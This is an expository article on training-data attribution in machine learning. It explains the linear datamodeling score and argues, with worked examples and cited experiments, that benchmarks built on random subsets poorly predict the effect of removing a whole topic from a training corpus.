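# Why attribution benchmarks based on random subsets say little about removing a whole topic from a training corpus

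## What does the linear datamodeling score measure?

In machine learning, training-data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributes to a given output or behaviour of a trained model. The examples, which can be photographs, sentences or web pages, together form the training corpus. Training repeatedly adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, to reduce the model's errors on the corpus. The finished parameters don't record which example caused which change, so attribution methods try to estimate this. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem into a model behaviour to explain, a training entity to credit with it (usually a single example, sometimes a word, a group or a whole dataset), and a numerical measure of the entity's influence on the behaviour.

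People use these numbers to find mislabelled examples, to trace a model's factual statements to their sources and to choose training data. They would also like to use them to plan deletions. A developer might want to train a model without any material on dangerous pathogens, and to know what else the model would lose before paying for the training run. An attribution method could forecast this if it were accurate enough. Researchers mostly check accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a paper on image generators, describes as the most widely used benchmark in the field. LDS measures how well a method forecasts the effects of random removals. Whether a high score also indicates accurate forecasts for the removal of a whole topic depends on how the score is calculated.

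### From retraining to a sum of scores

The surest way to learn how a document affected a model is to retrain without it and compare the two models, so retraining serves as the ground truth for attribution. The comparison needs a query, which is the test example or prompt used to measure the model, and an output function, which turns the model's response to the query into a single number. For a language model, the number may be the average log-probability of the words in a test passage. For a classifier, it is often log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) warn in *TRAK*, the paper that introduced LDS, that no attribution method can do well on LDS if a linear function of the training examples approximates the chosen output badly.

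Retraining a model for every document takes too much compute, and retraining for every combination of documents takes far more, since a corpus of n documents has 2ⁿ subsets. An attribution method avoids these runs by giving each training example an attribution score for each query. The score is positive if the example raises the model's output and negative if it lowers it, and a larger absolute value means a stronger effect.

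There are several ways to compute such a score. An influence function gives a first-order estimate of how the output changes when an example's weight in training changes slightly. It combines the gradient of the query's output, the gradient of the example's training loss, and the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the total loss curves around the trained parameters. A datamodel takes more computation, because it requires retraining on many random subsets and fitting a function that predicts the output from the list of included examples. If that function is linear, each example's coefficient is its score. For the small image dataset CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues fitted datamodels to as many as 300,000 trained models.

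Scores belong to single examples, while a deletion usually concerns many. The usual bridge between the two is addition. For a subset S of the corpus, the additive prediction is the sum of its members' scores:

$$g_q(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\tau_i(q)$$

Here τᵢ(q) is the score of example i for query q. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for attribution, states the underlying assumption that removing a set of examples has roughly the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Influence functions make this assumption because they use a first-order expansion in the examples' weights, which is a sum with one term per example. Linear datamodels and Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, are additive by definition. The assumption fails when documents can replace one another or are useful only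 together.

### Computing the score

LDS compares additive predictions with real retraining runs. The procedure goes as follows.

1. Draw M random subsets of the corpus, all of the same size. The share of the corpus that each subset keeps is the retained fraction, α. The removed fraction, r, is 1 − α.
2. Train models on each subset, usually several with different random seeds, and average their outputs on the query.
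3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of its members for the same query.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the M averaged outputs and the M sums.
5. Do the last two steps for every query and average the correlations.

As a formula, with Q queries, subsets S₁ to S_M, and f̄_q(S_j) for the averaged output of the models trained on subset S_j:

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\rho\Big(\big\{\bar f_q(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\;\big\{g_q(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

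The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's correlation, which replaces each value with its rank and measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones.

For example, suppose a corpus has four documents, a, b, c and d, and an attribution method scores them 4, 2, 1 and 0 for one query. With a retained fraction of one half, there are six possible subsets. Suppose also that a model has been retrained on each subset.

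| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Rank of sum | Retrained output | Rank of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 6 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| a, c | 5 | 2 | 0.7 | 3 |
| a, d | 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 |
| b, c | 3 | 4 | 0.3 | 4 |
| b, d | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| c, d | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 6 |

The rankings differ only in the order of the second and third pairs. When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6D/(M(M² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here D is 2 and M is 6, so LDS is 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94.

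Real scores are usually much lower, and even good results have mostly been moderate correlations. In *TRAK*, Park and colleagues reported an LDS of 0.27 for their method on CIFAR-10 and 0.42 on QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. A standard version of influence functions scored 0.04 and 0.11. Three years later, in *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) tested methods on GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The best, an influence-function method called EK-FAC, scored 0.39. Similarity between the model's internal representations of the training and test texts scored 0.01.

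### Order without size

Multiplying all four scores in the toy corpus by ten changes the sums to 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 but keeps their order, so LDS is still 0.94. LDS would also be 0.94 if the six retrained models had given outputs of 0.5009, 0.5007, 0.5008, 0.5003, 0.5002 and 0.5001, even though the choice of documents would have hardly affected them.

LDS also stays the same when a constant is added to every score, because all the subsets have the same size and every sum therefore changes by the same amount. For example, adding 100 to the score of each of the four documents leaves LDS unchanged, but the predicted effect of deleting document d goes from 0 to 100. A method's predictions could therefore be far off for every document without changing its LDS, as long as they were all off by the same amount.

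Errors of scale occur in practice. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) plotted predicted against measured losses for their own method and two established ones, TRAK and EK-FAC. The TRAK and EK-FAC predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plot. Their own method's predictions were also close in absolute terms, a difference that LDS does not measure.

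Someone deciding on a removal needs to know the size of its effect. Knowing that one deletion would hurt a capability more than another is of limited use if both might leave it practically intact. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* that any transformation that preserves order leaves rank correlations unchanged. For the effects of removals, they measure the error of the forecast itself.

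The addition in step 3 can change the result substantially. Some datamodels contain terms for combinations of documents, so their direct forecast for a subset need not be a sum of individual scores. On a reasoning task with eight groups of training data, the direct forecasts of one such datamodel had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the retrained outputs. When Heidari and colleagues reduced the same datamodel to one score per group and added those scores, as LDS requires, the correlation fell to 0.39. LDS evaluates only the sum of a method's scores, so representing combinations well does not raise a method's LDS.

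LDS is a mean over queries, often hundreds or thousands, drawn without regard to subject. When a topic is removed, the relevant queries are the few on that topic, and the forecasts for those may be much better or much worse than average.

### How much the tests remove

LDS is often computed on random halves of the training set, so the common description of these as "small subsets" is loose. Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves, trained five models on each and averaged over 2,000 queries, and many later papers copied the design. Li and colleagues also kept half the data and used 100 subsets, with five GPT-2-small runs on each. Their corpus, WikiText-103, had 232,585 passages, so each subset left out more than 116,000. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) also keeps half the data and uses 100 subsets, or 64 for image-generating diffusion models.

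Other tests remove far less. Ilyas and Engstrom dropped between 1% and 20% of the data at random. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports results for randomly removing 1% and 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so the smaller removal takes out 500.

The LDS depends heavily on the fraction of training data removed. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped a random 1% of CIFAR-10, their method reached an LDS of 0.96, while existing methods reached about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with roughly two billion parameters, it reached 0.97. The method computes the influence function exactly by differentiating through the entire training run, and an exact first-order estimate should be nearly perfect for small changes. Its LDS was lower at 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to curvature, which makes a linear prediction less accurate as the training set moves further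 from the full corpus. Scores from a 1% test and a 50% test are therefore not comparable.

Park and colleagues tested whether TRAK's results depend on the fraction of data retained. They computed scores with models trained on halves of the data, then measured LDS on subsets that kept 75% of it. Queries with a high LDS in one setting tended to have a high LDS in the other. This is decent evidence that a method's LDS is not specific to one subset size. It is not evidence about subsets chosen in a different way, because all of these tests, which remove from 1% to 50% of the data, choose the subset at random.

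The number of training runs required also limits where the test can be used. One hundred subsets with five seeds each require 500 runs. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) groups LDS with two other retraining-based checks, leave-one-out correlation and a "brittleness" test of how easily removals change a prediction. All three typically need hundreds or thousands of runs. Li and colleagues considered that infeasible for their models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. Instead, they trained the finished model for one more step on the top-scored examples for a query and measured how much the probability of the query text rose. The direct evidence from LDS therefore comes mostly from small models and from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

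### Training noise

Two training runs on the same subset give somewhat different outputs if their random seeds differ, because the seed fixes the starting parameters and the order in which the examples arrive. Part of the variation among the M outputs therefore comes from the seed rather than the documents in each subset, and no attribution method can predict it. Ilyas and Engstrom call this part irreducible error. They remove it by fixing the seed, so their forecasts concern one particular model, whereas the usual LDS concerns the average model that a training procedure would produce.

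Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much this noise distorts the benchmark. They retrained models on 300 subsets with 40 seeds each for CIFAR-10, and on 400 subsets with 20 seeds each for QNLI and for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a smaller text collection. This let them split the variance of the outputs into a part due to the subset (the signal) and a part due to the seed (the noise). For a single run, the median ratio of noise to signal over queries was 3.43 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 on QNLI and 0.39 on WikiText-2. On CIFAR-10, then, changing the seed moves a typical output more than training on a different random half of the data.

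If λ is that ratio and K the number of seeds per subset, the noise shrinks the measured correlation by a known factor:

$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{noise-free}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/K}}$$

The formula holds for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses values rather than ranks. With the usual five seeds, it gives a factor of about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, 0.98 on QNLI and 0.96 on WikiText-2. A method whose predictions correlate at 0.50 with the noise-free outputs would therefore show a correlation of about 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on QNLI. This difference in the factor, rather than in the quality of the scores, may explain some of the gap between *TRAK*'s results on these two datasets.

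The remedy is to estimate the noise instead of averaging it away. One trains at least two models per subset, measures how much they disagree, and subtracts the corresponding amount from the variance of the averaged outputs before computing the correlation. Vary and colleagues reproduced the standard five-seed LDS with two seeds per subset, and needed two to five times fewer retraining runs for the same accuracy. A separate correction is needed when there are few subsets, because Spearman's correlation is then slightly too low on average. Averaging over thousands of queries does not remove this bias, since it is in the same direction each time. With the correction, 32 subsets of CIFAR-10 gave as accurate a result as 96 without it.

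Vary and colleagues converted corrected Pearson correlations back to Spearman's by assuming that predictions and outputs jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in two dimensions. The assumption holds fairly well, since across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of seeds, the relation between the two correlations stayed within 0.006 of what a Gaussian would give. On QNLI and WikiText-2, however, the distributions depart from the Gaussian shape even after averaging over seeds, and on WikiText-2 averaging makes the departure more visible.

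The near-Gaussian shape is expected, because a sum of scores over thousands of randomly included examples tends towards a bell curve, just as the number of heads in thousands of coin tosses does. Most random halves resemble one another, and their sums and outputs cluster around the middle. LDS measures how well a method orders the points within that cluster. The corrections make this measurement more accurate and reduce the compute it needs, but they don't change the kind of subset tested. In all three main experiments, every subset is a random half, drawn so that each possible half is equally likely.

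### Targeted removal

A targeted removal means deleting all, or nearly all, training documents that share a chosen subject, source or feature, then retraining the model. In the toy corpus, if a and b are the only two documents on some topic, the targeted removal leaves c and d, and the last row of the table gives the result. One in six of the possible random halves of this corpus is that same subset, but a random half of a real corpus will almost never exclude every document on a sizeable topic.

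*Concept-TRAK* rejects LDS for this sort of reason. It traces concepts such as "eyeglasses" in pictures of faces, and many such attributes occur in more than half of the dataset, so many examples of the concept remain after a partial random removal. The paper adds that a model's probability of generating a class can respond unevenly to removals, changing sharply once enough samples are gone. It instead uses a retrieval test, which checks whether the top-scored images contain the concept. This avoids the problem of remaining examples, but it involves no retraining, so it lacks the ground truth that made LDS attractive.

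Deleting the examples with the highest attribution scores is a different operation again, because the method being tested determines which examples are deleted, and they may leave out much of a topic. In Quirke and colleagues' comparison of four methods on GPT-2, exact differentiation through training had an LDS of 0.98, against 0.39 for the runner-up. They suggest methods of this kind for ambitious filtering of biosecurity knowledge, and they used this one to score the individual tokens (words or pieces of words) in a 130-million-token set for fine-tuning a language model with 7 billion parameters. Retraining without the top-scored 10% raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, about 20 times the 0.003 increase from retraining without a random 10%. But 85% of the fine-tuning set came from a collection meant to represent hazardous knowledge, so deleting a tenth of the tokens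 left most of the topic in place.

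## How much of a topic does a random subset remove?

A random subset leaves out roughly the same share of every large topic in the corpus. If it leaves out half of all documents, it leaves out about half of those on chemistry and half of those on cooking, while targeted removal leaves out every document on one topic and nothing else.

### Counting the documents

Take a corpus of N = 100,000 documents, K = 1,000 of them on the topic in question. If a subset keeps n documents at random, the number of topic documents in it follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, such as the number of hearts in a hand of cards. Its mean and standard deviation are:

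$$\text{mean}=n\frac{K}{N},\qquad \text{s.d.}=\sqrt{n\,\frac{K}{N}\Big(1-\frac{K}{N}\Big)\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

A random half has n = 50,000, so it keeps 500 topic documents on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. Among 100 random halves, the one with the fewest topic documents would typically have around 460. A half with none at all would lie almost 32 standard deviations below the mean. The exact probability of drawing one is a product of 1,000 fractions, each equal to or slightly below one half:

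$$P(\text{no topic documents})=\prod_{i=0}^{999}\frac{50{,}000-i}{100{,}000-i}\approx 10^{-303}$$

Drawing more subsets doesn't help. Even with a billion random halves, the chance that at least one excludes the whole topic is about 10⁻²⁹⁴. Changing the retained fraction changes the exponent a lot, but the chance remains negligible in practice.

| Removal | Topic documents kept | Chance that none remain |
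|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 990 ± 3 | about 10⁻²⁴³⁰ |
| Random 50% | 500 ± 16 | about 10⁻³⁰³ |
| Random 90% | 100 ± 9 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| Targeted | 0 | certain |

A random 1% deletion removes 1,000 documents, as many as the targeted removal, but only about 10 of them are on the topic.

Very small topics are an exception. A random half has a 1 in 128 chance of missing all of a topic with seven documents, so a benchmark with 100 subsets has a roughly even chance of including at least one that does. Adding more subsets raises the size of topic that might be missed entirely, but only slowly. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the method of that name, trained 1.5 million image classifiers on random tenths of CIFAR-10. Even with that many subsets, only about one would be expected to miss a given group of 135 images completely, and each of the dataset's ten classes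 has 5,000 training images.

Random subsets also keep the topic's share of the corpus nearly constant. In the example, the topic makes up 1% of the full corpus and 1% of a random half, give or take 0.03 percentage points. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how a model changes when the topic makes up a smaller share of the training data.

### A constructed example

A method can get a perfect score on the benchmark and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing a whole topic. The following hypothetical example uses made-up numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

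Suppose that the model's output on a query depends only on how many documents explain a certain chemical reaction. Of these, k are on the topic to be removed, and u are outside documents, such as a biography of a chemist that explains the reaction in passing. The output is ln(k + u), so returns diminish, and each doubling of the number of relevant documents adds about 0.69. All other documents have no effect and get a score of zero.

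Let the full corpus have k = 1,000 and u = 10. A random half then keeps about 505 of the 1,010 relevant documents, with a standard deviation of 16. The logarithm is almost straight over this narrow range, because its slope, 1/x, changes only from 1/489 to 1/521 within one standard deviation of the mean. A straight line fitted to the outputs accounts for about 99.95% of their variance (R² ≈ 0.9995).

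Without training noise, the LDS is 1, because every additional relevant document raises both the sum of scores and the output, which makes the two rankings identical. Measuring the size of the errors as well as the order would not reveal a problem either, because the straight line also predicts the size of the output correctly on random halves.

The slope of the line is 1/505, so each relevant document gets a score of about 0.00198. The scores of the 1,000 topic documents add up to a predicted drop of 1.98. The true drop is ln 1,010 − ln 10, or 4.62.

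Now let u = 1,000. A random half keeps about 1,000 of the 2,000 relevant documents, so each document's score is about 0.001 and the predicted drop is 1.00. The true drop is ln 2,000 − ln 1,000, or 0.69. The LDS is again 1, but this time the predicted drop is too high.

In general, the two quantities are:

$$\text{predicted drop}\approx\frac{2k}{k+u},\qquad \text{true drop}=\ln\frac{k+u}{u}$$

An influence function uses the slope at the full corpus, 1/(k + u), so it predicts k/(k + u), which is half as much. It ranks the random subsets just as well.

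| Outside documents (u) | Prediction from random halves | Prediction from influence function | True drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 4.62 |
| 255 | 1.59 | 0.80 | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Whether the forecast from random halves understates or overstates the loss depends on how many relevant documents remain after the removal. With 10 outside documents, the number of relevant documents falls from 1,010 to 10. Nearly all of the damage comes at the end, where the curve is far steeper than at 505, where the random halves measured its slope, so the forecast understates the loss. With 1,000 outside documents, the number falls from 2,000 to 1,000. The random halves measured the slope at 1,000, the steepest point in that range, so the forecast overstates the loss. With about 255 outside documents, the two errors cancel and the forecast happens to be right.

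Someone who has already trained the full model can measure its output and only needs to predict the output of the model trained without the topic. With u = 1,000, this corrects the prediction, because the model without the topic has as many relevant documents as an average random half. With u = 10, it makes the prediction worse, reducing the predicted drop from 1.98 to 1.67.

The targeted removal takes out 1% of the corpus, the same share as the random deletions whose effects Ilyas and Engstrom forecast almost perfectly. But when u = 10, even an exact influence function would underestimate the effect of the targeted removal by a factor of more than four, because the deleted documents can all substitute for one another.

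In real benchmarks, training noise makes the bend in the curve even harder to detect. The noise that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 implies that, even after averaging five seeds, the noise variance is about 0.69 times the variance due to the choice of subset. In the example with 10 outside documents, the bend accounts for about 0.0005 of the variance due to the choice of subset, which is less than a thousandth of the noise variance.

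### Interpolation and extrapolation

If a method has been tested on random halves of a corpus, predicting the result of another random half is interpolation, because the new half resembles the tested ones. No tested subset comes close to removing a whole topic, so predicting the result of that removal is extrapolation. The test validates the method only on the distribution it samples from, and applying the score to other cases requires a further assumption. In the corpus of 100,000 documents, only about 10⁻³⁰³ of the random halves exclude the whole topic, so a method could be wrong about every one of them with no measurable change in its score.

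Ilyas and colleagues called deliberately chosen subsets "out-of-distribution" and wrote that using a datamodel's predictions there was "not a priori guaranteed to work". They also explained why keeping a large fraction of the training data in each subset can hide a group's importance. In their example, a classifier is tested on a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If every subset keeps plenty of similar photographs, the classifier always gets the image right and its output hardly varies. A datamodel may then give each of those photographs almost no weight, even if together they matter a great deal.

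Keeping less data should help, since more of each group is then missing. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in a simulation, using linear regression on 125 examples with overlapping groups that each covered 10% to 50% of the data. They fitted datamodels at different retained fractions and compared the predicted and actual effects of removing each group. Low retained fractions worked better for large groups and high ones for small groups. But groups with so few examples can disappear by chance. A random tenth of the 125 examples would miss a group of 12 more than a quarter of the time, whereas the topic of 1,000 documents practically never disappears.

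Keeping less data also makes the model less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that were 93% accurate with the full training set and about 72% accurate with a tenth of it. Scores fitted to such small subsets describe much weaker models than the one whose training data someone wants to edit.

An experiment by Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, shows the gap between the two kinds of removal. They trained small language models on web text mixed with four families of synthetic arithmetic texts, such as worked examples and code traces. For their main model, with 152 million parameters, they computed exact influence functions over four short stretches of training, where the median LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. Each test removed a random 256 of 25,600 blocks of text, which included about 32 of the 3,200 blocks in each arithmetic family, give or take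 5.

Lee and colleagues then deleted whole families and continued training from a saved checkpoint. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. They say these deletions fall far outside the regime that the scores approximate, partly because they trained for eight passes over the data instead of two. Deleting the families with the largest share of extreme scores did the most damage. But the average score in each family was close to zero and changed sign between stretches of training, so a sum of scores would have predicted the amount of damage poorly.

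### Does the response stay straight?

Extrapolating from random subsets can be accurate. If the output falls in a straight line as the number of topic documents drops to zero, the slope measured on random subsets applies all the way down, and the sum of scores correctly predicts the effect of removing the topic. Whether the output does this is an empirical question. Ilyas and colleagues' datamodels predicted the effects of many deliberate removals well, though none of these exceeded 2.6% of the training set.

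There is some evidence that a language model's accuracy on factual questions rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of relevant training documents. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000, an average of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. If the same curve holds for a single fact, removing the last few documents lowers accuracy far more than removing the first few thousand.

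These figures compare different questions, which may differ in other ways. Kandpal and colleagues therefore retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model after deleting all the documents they had counted for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many documents. This is good evidence that the documents caused the model's knowledge, but it can't establish the shape of the curve, because the experiment tested each question only with all of its documents or none.

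Other curves bend the opposite way. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and varied their share of the training data. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% or less of the mixture, and about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. A straight line through the results at 30% and 40%, extended to a share of zero, would predict a loss of 320 percentage points, although recall could fall by only 80. Random subsets would not reveal the threshold, because they keep each topic's share nearly constant. Few real topics take up 30% of a corpus, but Gu and colleagues found that the threshold is lower for larger models.

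Even if the curve is known, estimating the effect of removing a topic requires knowing how many documents outside it teach the same thing, and topic labels may not show this. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a test on 50 facts for which annotators had marked the supporting documents. Retraining without any of the marked documents lowered accuracy by only 9 percentage points. Removing the documents selected by BM25, a standard keyword-search method, lowered it by 15 points, although they included only 76% of the marked documents. The model had evidently learned much of this knowledge from documents that nobody had marked. *Rewriting History* (2025), which edits training data and tracks what a language model then learns, likewise reports that removing the documents relevant to a fact does not always prevent the model from learning it.

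## What happens when documents substitute for or depend on one another?

Two training documents interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is also in the training set. They are redundant if they can replace one another, as when two encyclopedia articles contain the same fact. Removing both articles then has a large effect, even though removing either one alone has little. Documents are complementary if they are useful only together. For example, one might give a chemist's birthplace and another the town's country, and a model needs both to name the chemist's country of birth. Adding up attribution scores gives the correct effect for every possible removal only if there is no redundancy or complementarity.

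### Single, pairwise and higher terms

Let zᵢ be 1 if document i is in the training set and 0 if it is not. The output v of the retrained model is then a function of a list of ones and zeros, and every such function has exactly one expansion of this form:

$$v(z)=c_0+\sum_i c_i z_i+\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}\,z_iz_j+\sum_{i<j<k}c_{ijk}\,z_iz_jz_k+\cdots$$

Here c₀ is the output without any of the documents, and cᵢ is the change from adding document i alone. The pairwise coefficient cᵢⱼ is the additional change when documents i and j are both present, beyond the sum of their separate contributions. If both documents help the model, a negative cᵢⱼ indicates that they are redundant, and a positive one that they complement each other. Higher-order terms capture interactions among three or more documents. An additive prediction leaves out all the interaction terms, including the pairwise ones.

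With two documents and one query, the output v is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not. If either document is enough, v = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂. If the model needs both, v = z₁z₂.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from removing one document | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two single drops | 0 | 2 |
| Drop from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Score of each document, fitted to random halves | 0.5 | 0.5 |

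When either of two documents is enough on its own, removing one has no effect, but removing both has the full effect. When the model needs both, removing either one has the full effect, so the two separate effects add up to twice the effect of removing both. Choosing different scores can't solve the problem. If the full effect is 1, matching the single removals in the redundant case requires both scores to be 0, while matching the joint removal requires them to add up to 1.

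The last row shows the scores a linear datamodel would learn if each document had an even chance of being in each training subset. A redundant document makes a difference only in subsets that lack the other document, and a complementary document only in subsets that contain it. Each case covers half of the subsets, so every score is 0.5. The scores happen to add up to the correct effect of removing both documents, but they are the same for redundant and complementary pairs, and in both cases they give the wrong effect for removing just one document.

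With more documents, the sum of the scores is wrong too. Suppose any one of ten documents is enough. Each then matters only in the 1 in 512 random halves that lack the other nine, so the ten scores add up to about 0.02. If the model needs all ten, each document matters only in the 1 in 512 random halves that contain the other nine, and the sum is again about 0.02. The drop from removing all ten is 1 in both cases. Removing the documents one at a time from the full corpus would instead give a sum of 0 in the redundant case and 10 in the complementary one.

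### What a linear fit leaves out

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, worked out in general what a linear datamodel captures. They assume that each example enters a subset independently with probability p, which plays the role of the retained fraction. They then rewrite the expansion in standardised variables, which have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the random subsets:

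$$v(z)=\sum_{S}\hat v_S\prod_{i\in S}\phi_i,\qquad \phi_i=\frac{z_i-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The sum runs over all sets S of examples, including the empty set, whose term is the average output. The terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients of the other terms.

From this, Saunshi and colleagues derive both the scores and the error of the best linear fit. The score of example i is its first-order coefficient divided by √(p(1 − p)), which equals the average change in output from adding the example to a random subset. The mean squared error of the fit on random subsets is the total squared weight of all the terms that involve two or more examples:

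$$\text{error}=\sum_{|S|\ge 2}\hat v_S^{\,2}$$

The scores depend on p because a document's average effect depends on which other documents are usually present. In the two-document cases with p = 0.5, every first-order coefficient is 0.25, and the pairwise coefficient is −0.25 for redundancy and +0.25 for complementarity. The error is the square of the pairwise coefficient, which is 0.0625 in both cases, so the two fits would score equally well in a test on random subsets.

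Saunshi and colleagues estimated the total weight of the higher-order terms without fitting a datamodel. They trained image classifiers on pairs of subsets that overlapped to different degrees. As the overlap shrinks, terms that involve many examples stop contributing to the similarity of the two outputs sooner than first-order terms do, so their share can be estimated from how quickly the similarity falls. The experiment used random halves of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For almost half of 1,000 test images, the higher-order terms made up less than a tenth of the mean squared output.

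That is a lenient measure, because the mean squared output includes the square of the average. If a classifier is confidently right about an image whichever half it trains on, the average is large and the higher terms are small by comparison, even if a linear model explains none of the variation. This may partly explain why the fit looked best for images far from the classifier's decision boundary.

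### From random error to group error

A small error on random subsets puts only a weak limit on the error for a particular group. Saunshi and colleagues derive the average effect of deleting a group G from a random subset. With θᵢ for the datamodel's scores, it is:

$$p\sum_{i\in G}\theta_i\;-\sum_{S\subseteq G,\;|S|\ge2}(-1)^{|S|}\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{|S|/2}\hat v_S$$

The first part is the additive prediction, multiplied by p because each member of the group was present in only a fraction p of the subsets. The second part has a term for every combination of two or more members. A group of ten has 1,013 such combinations, and if p is above one half, the weight on each coefficient grows exponentially with the size of the combination.

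For the two documents above, the additive part is 0.5 whether either document is enough or the model needs both. The pairwise term raises the effect to 0.75 in the first case and lowers it to 0.25 in the second, so the same scores correspond to effects that differ by a factor of three.

Saunshi and colleagues also give an upper bound on the second part:

$$\text{error for the group}<\frac{\sqrt{\text{error on random subsets}}}{(1-p)^{|G|/2}}$$

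The quantity (1 − p)^|G| is the probability that a random subset misses the whole group. The lower this probability, the less we can infer from the benchmark error about the effect of removing the group. For ten documents and p = 0.5, the bound multiplies the square root of the benchmark error by 32. For a topic of 1,000 documents, the multiplier is about 10¹⁵⁰, which makes the bound useless but doesn't mean that real errors are anywhere near that large.

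### A threshold example

Saunshi and colleagues construct a case in which the gap between the joint effect and the sum really does grow exponentially. A classifier gets a test image right if the training set contains more than half of a certain set A of closely related examples, and wrong otherwise. The deleted group G is part of A. The joint effect is then at least this many times the sum of the single effects:

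$$\frac{\big(2(1-p)\big)^{-(|G|-1)}}{|G|}$$

With p = 0.75 and a group of ten, this is 2⁹/10, or about 51. The result requires p above one half and a jump from wrong to right at exactly half of A. The proof also uses approximations that assume A is large and the deleted group is a small share of it.

The ratio doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to matter. Let A have 100 examples, of which a random subset contains 75 on average. Deleting ten of them lowers the probability of a correct answer by about 0.00005, while the single effects add up to about 0.0000009. The sum is too small by a factor of 51, but both effects are too small to notice. Deleting 40 brings the average count down to 45, below the threshold, and lowers the probability of a correct answer by 0.95, while the single effects add up to 0.000004. The lemma doesn't cover this case, because 40 examples are not a small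 share of A, but the figures follow from the binomial distribution.

Saunshi and colleagues immediately offer a reply to their own example. Suppose that the probability of a correct answer, f, rises smoothly along an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve instead of jumping. If s is the share of A in the training set, and a and b are constants that set the steepness and position of the curve, then:

$$f=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(s-b)}}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \ln\frac{f}{1-f}=a(s-b)$$

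The log-odds on the right are linear in s, so every example changes them by the same amount, whatever else is present. A group's effect on the log-odds is therefore exactly the sum of its examples' individual effects. The datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues predict a similar quantity, the margin, which is the log of the ratio of the correct label's probability to that of the most probable incorrect label. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that predicting the margin may help explain why summed datamodel scores have worked for groups.

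The reply depends on the curve being a sigmoid of a simple count, and it doesn't help with documents that fully substitute for one another. Suppose the log-odds are 3 with either document or both, and −3 with neither. Removing one document then lowers the log-odds by 0, while removing both lowers them by 6. Measuring the output on another scale wouldn't change this, because equal outputs stay equal on any scale.

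### Accuracy and log-odds

The choice of scale matters because capability tests usually measure accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Kandpal and colleagues measured accuracy after deleting documents, and Lee and colleagues counted solved problems. A multiple-choice answer counts as right if it has a higher probability than every alternative, so accuracy on a single question has a sharp threshold like the one in the example, even when the log-odds change gradually.

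Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of ten documents raises the log-odds of the correct one by 1, for a total change from −5 to 5. The documents do not interact on the log-odds scale. Together, they raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.007 to 0.993.

| Documents removed | Log-odds | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.993 | right |
| 1 | 4 | 0.982 | right |
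| 4 | 1 | 0.731 | right |
| 6 | −1 | 0.269 | wrong |
| 10 | −5 | 0.007 | wrong |

Removing one document lowers the probability by 0.011, so ten such effects add up to 0.11, but removing all ten documents lowers it by 0.99. Removing one document doesn't change the answer itself. An easy remedy in this case is to add up the effects in log-odds and convert the total to a probability or an answer at the end. The conversion works only if the predicted changes are the right size, which LDS doesn't measure.

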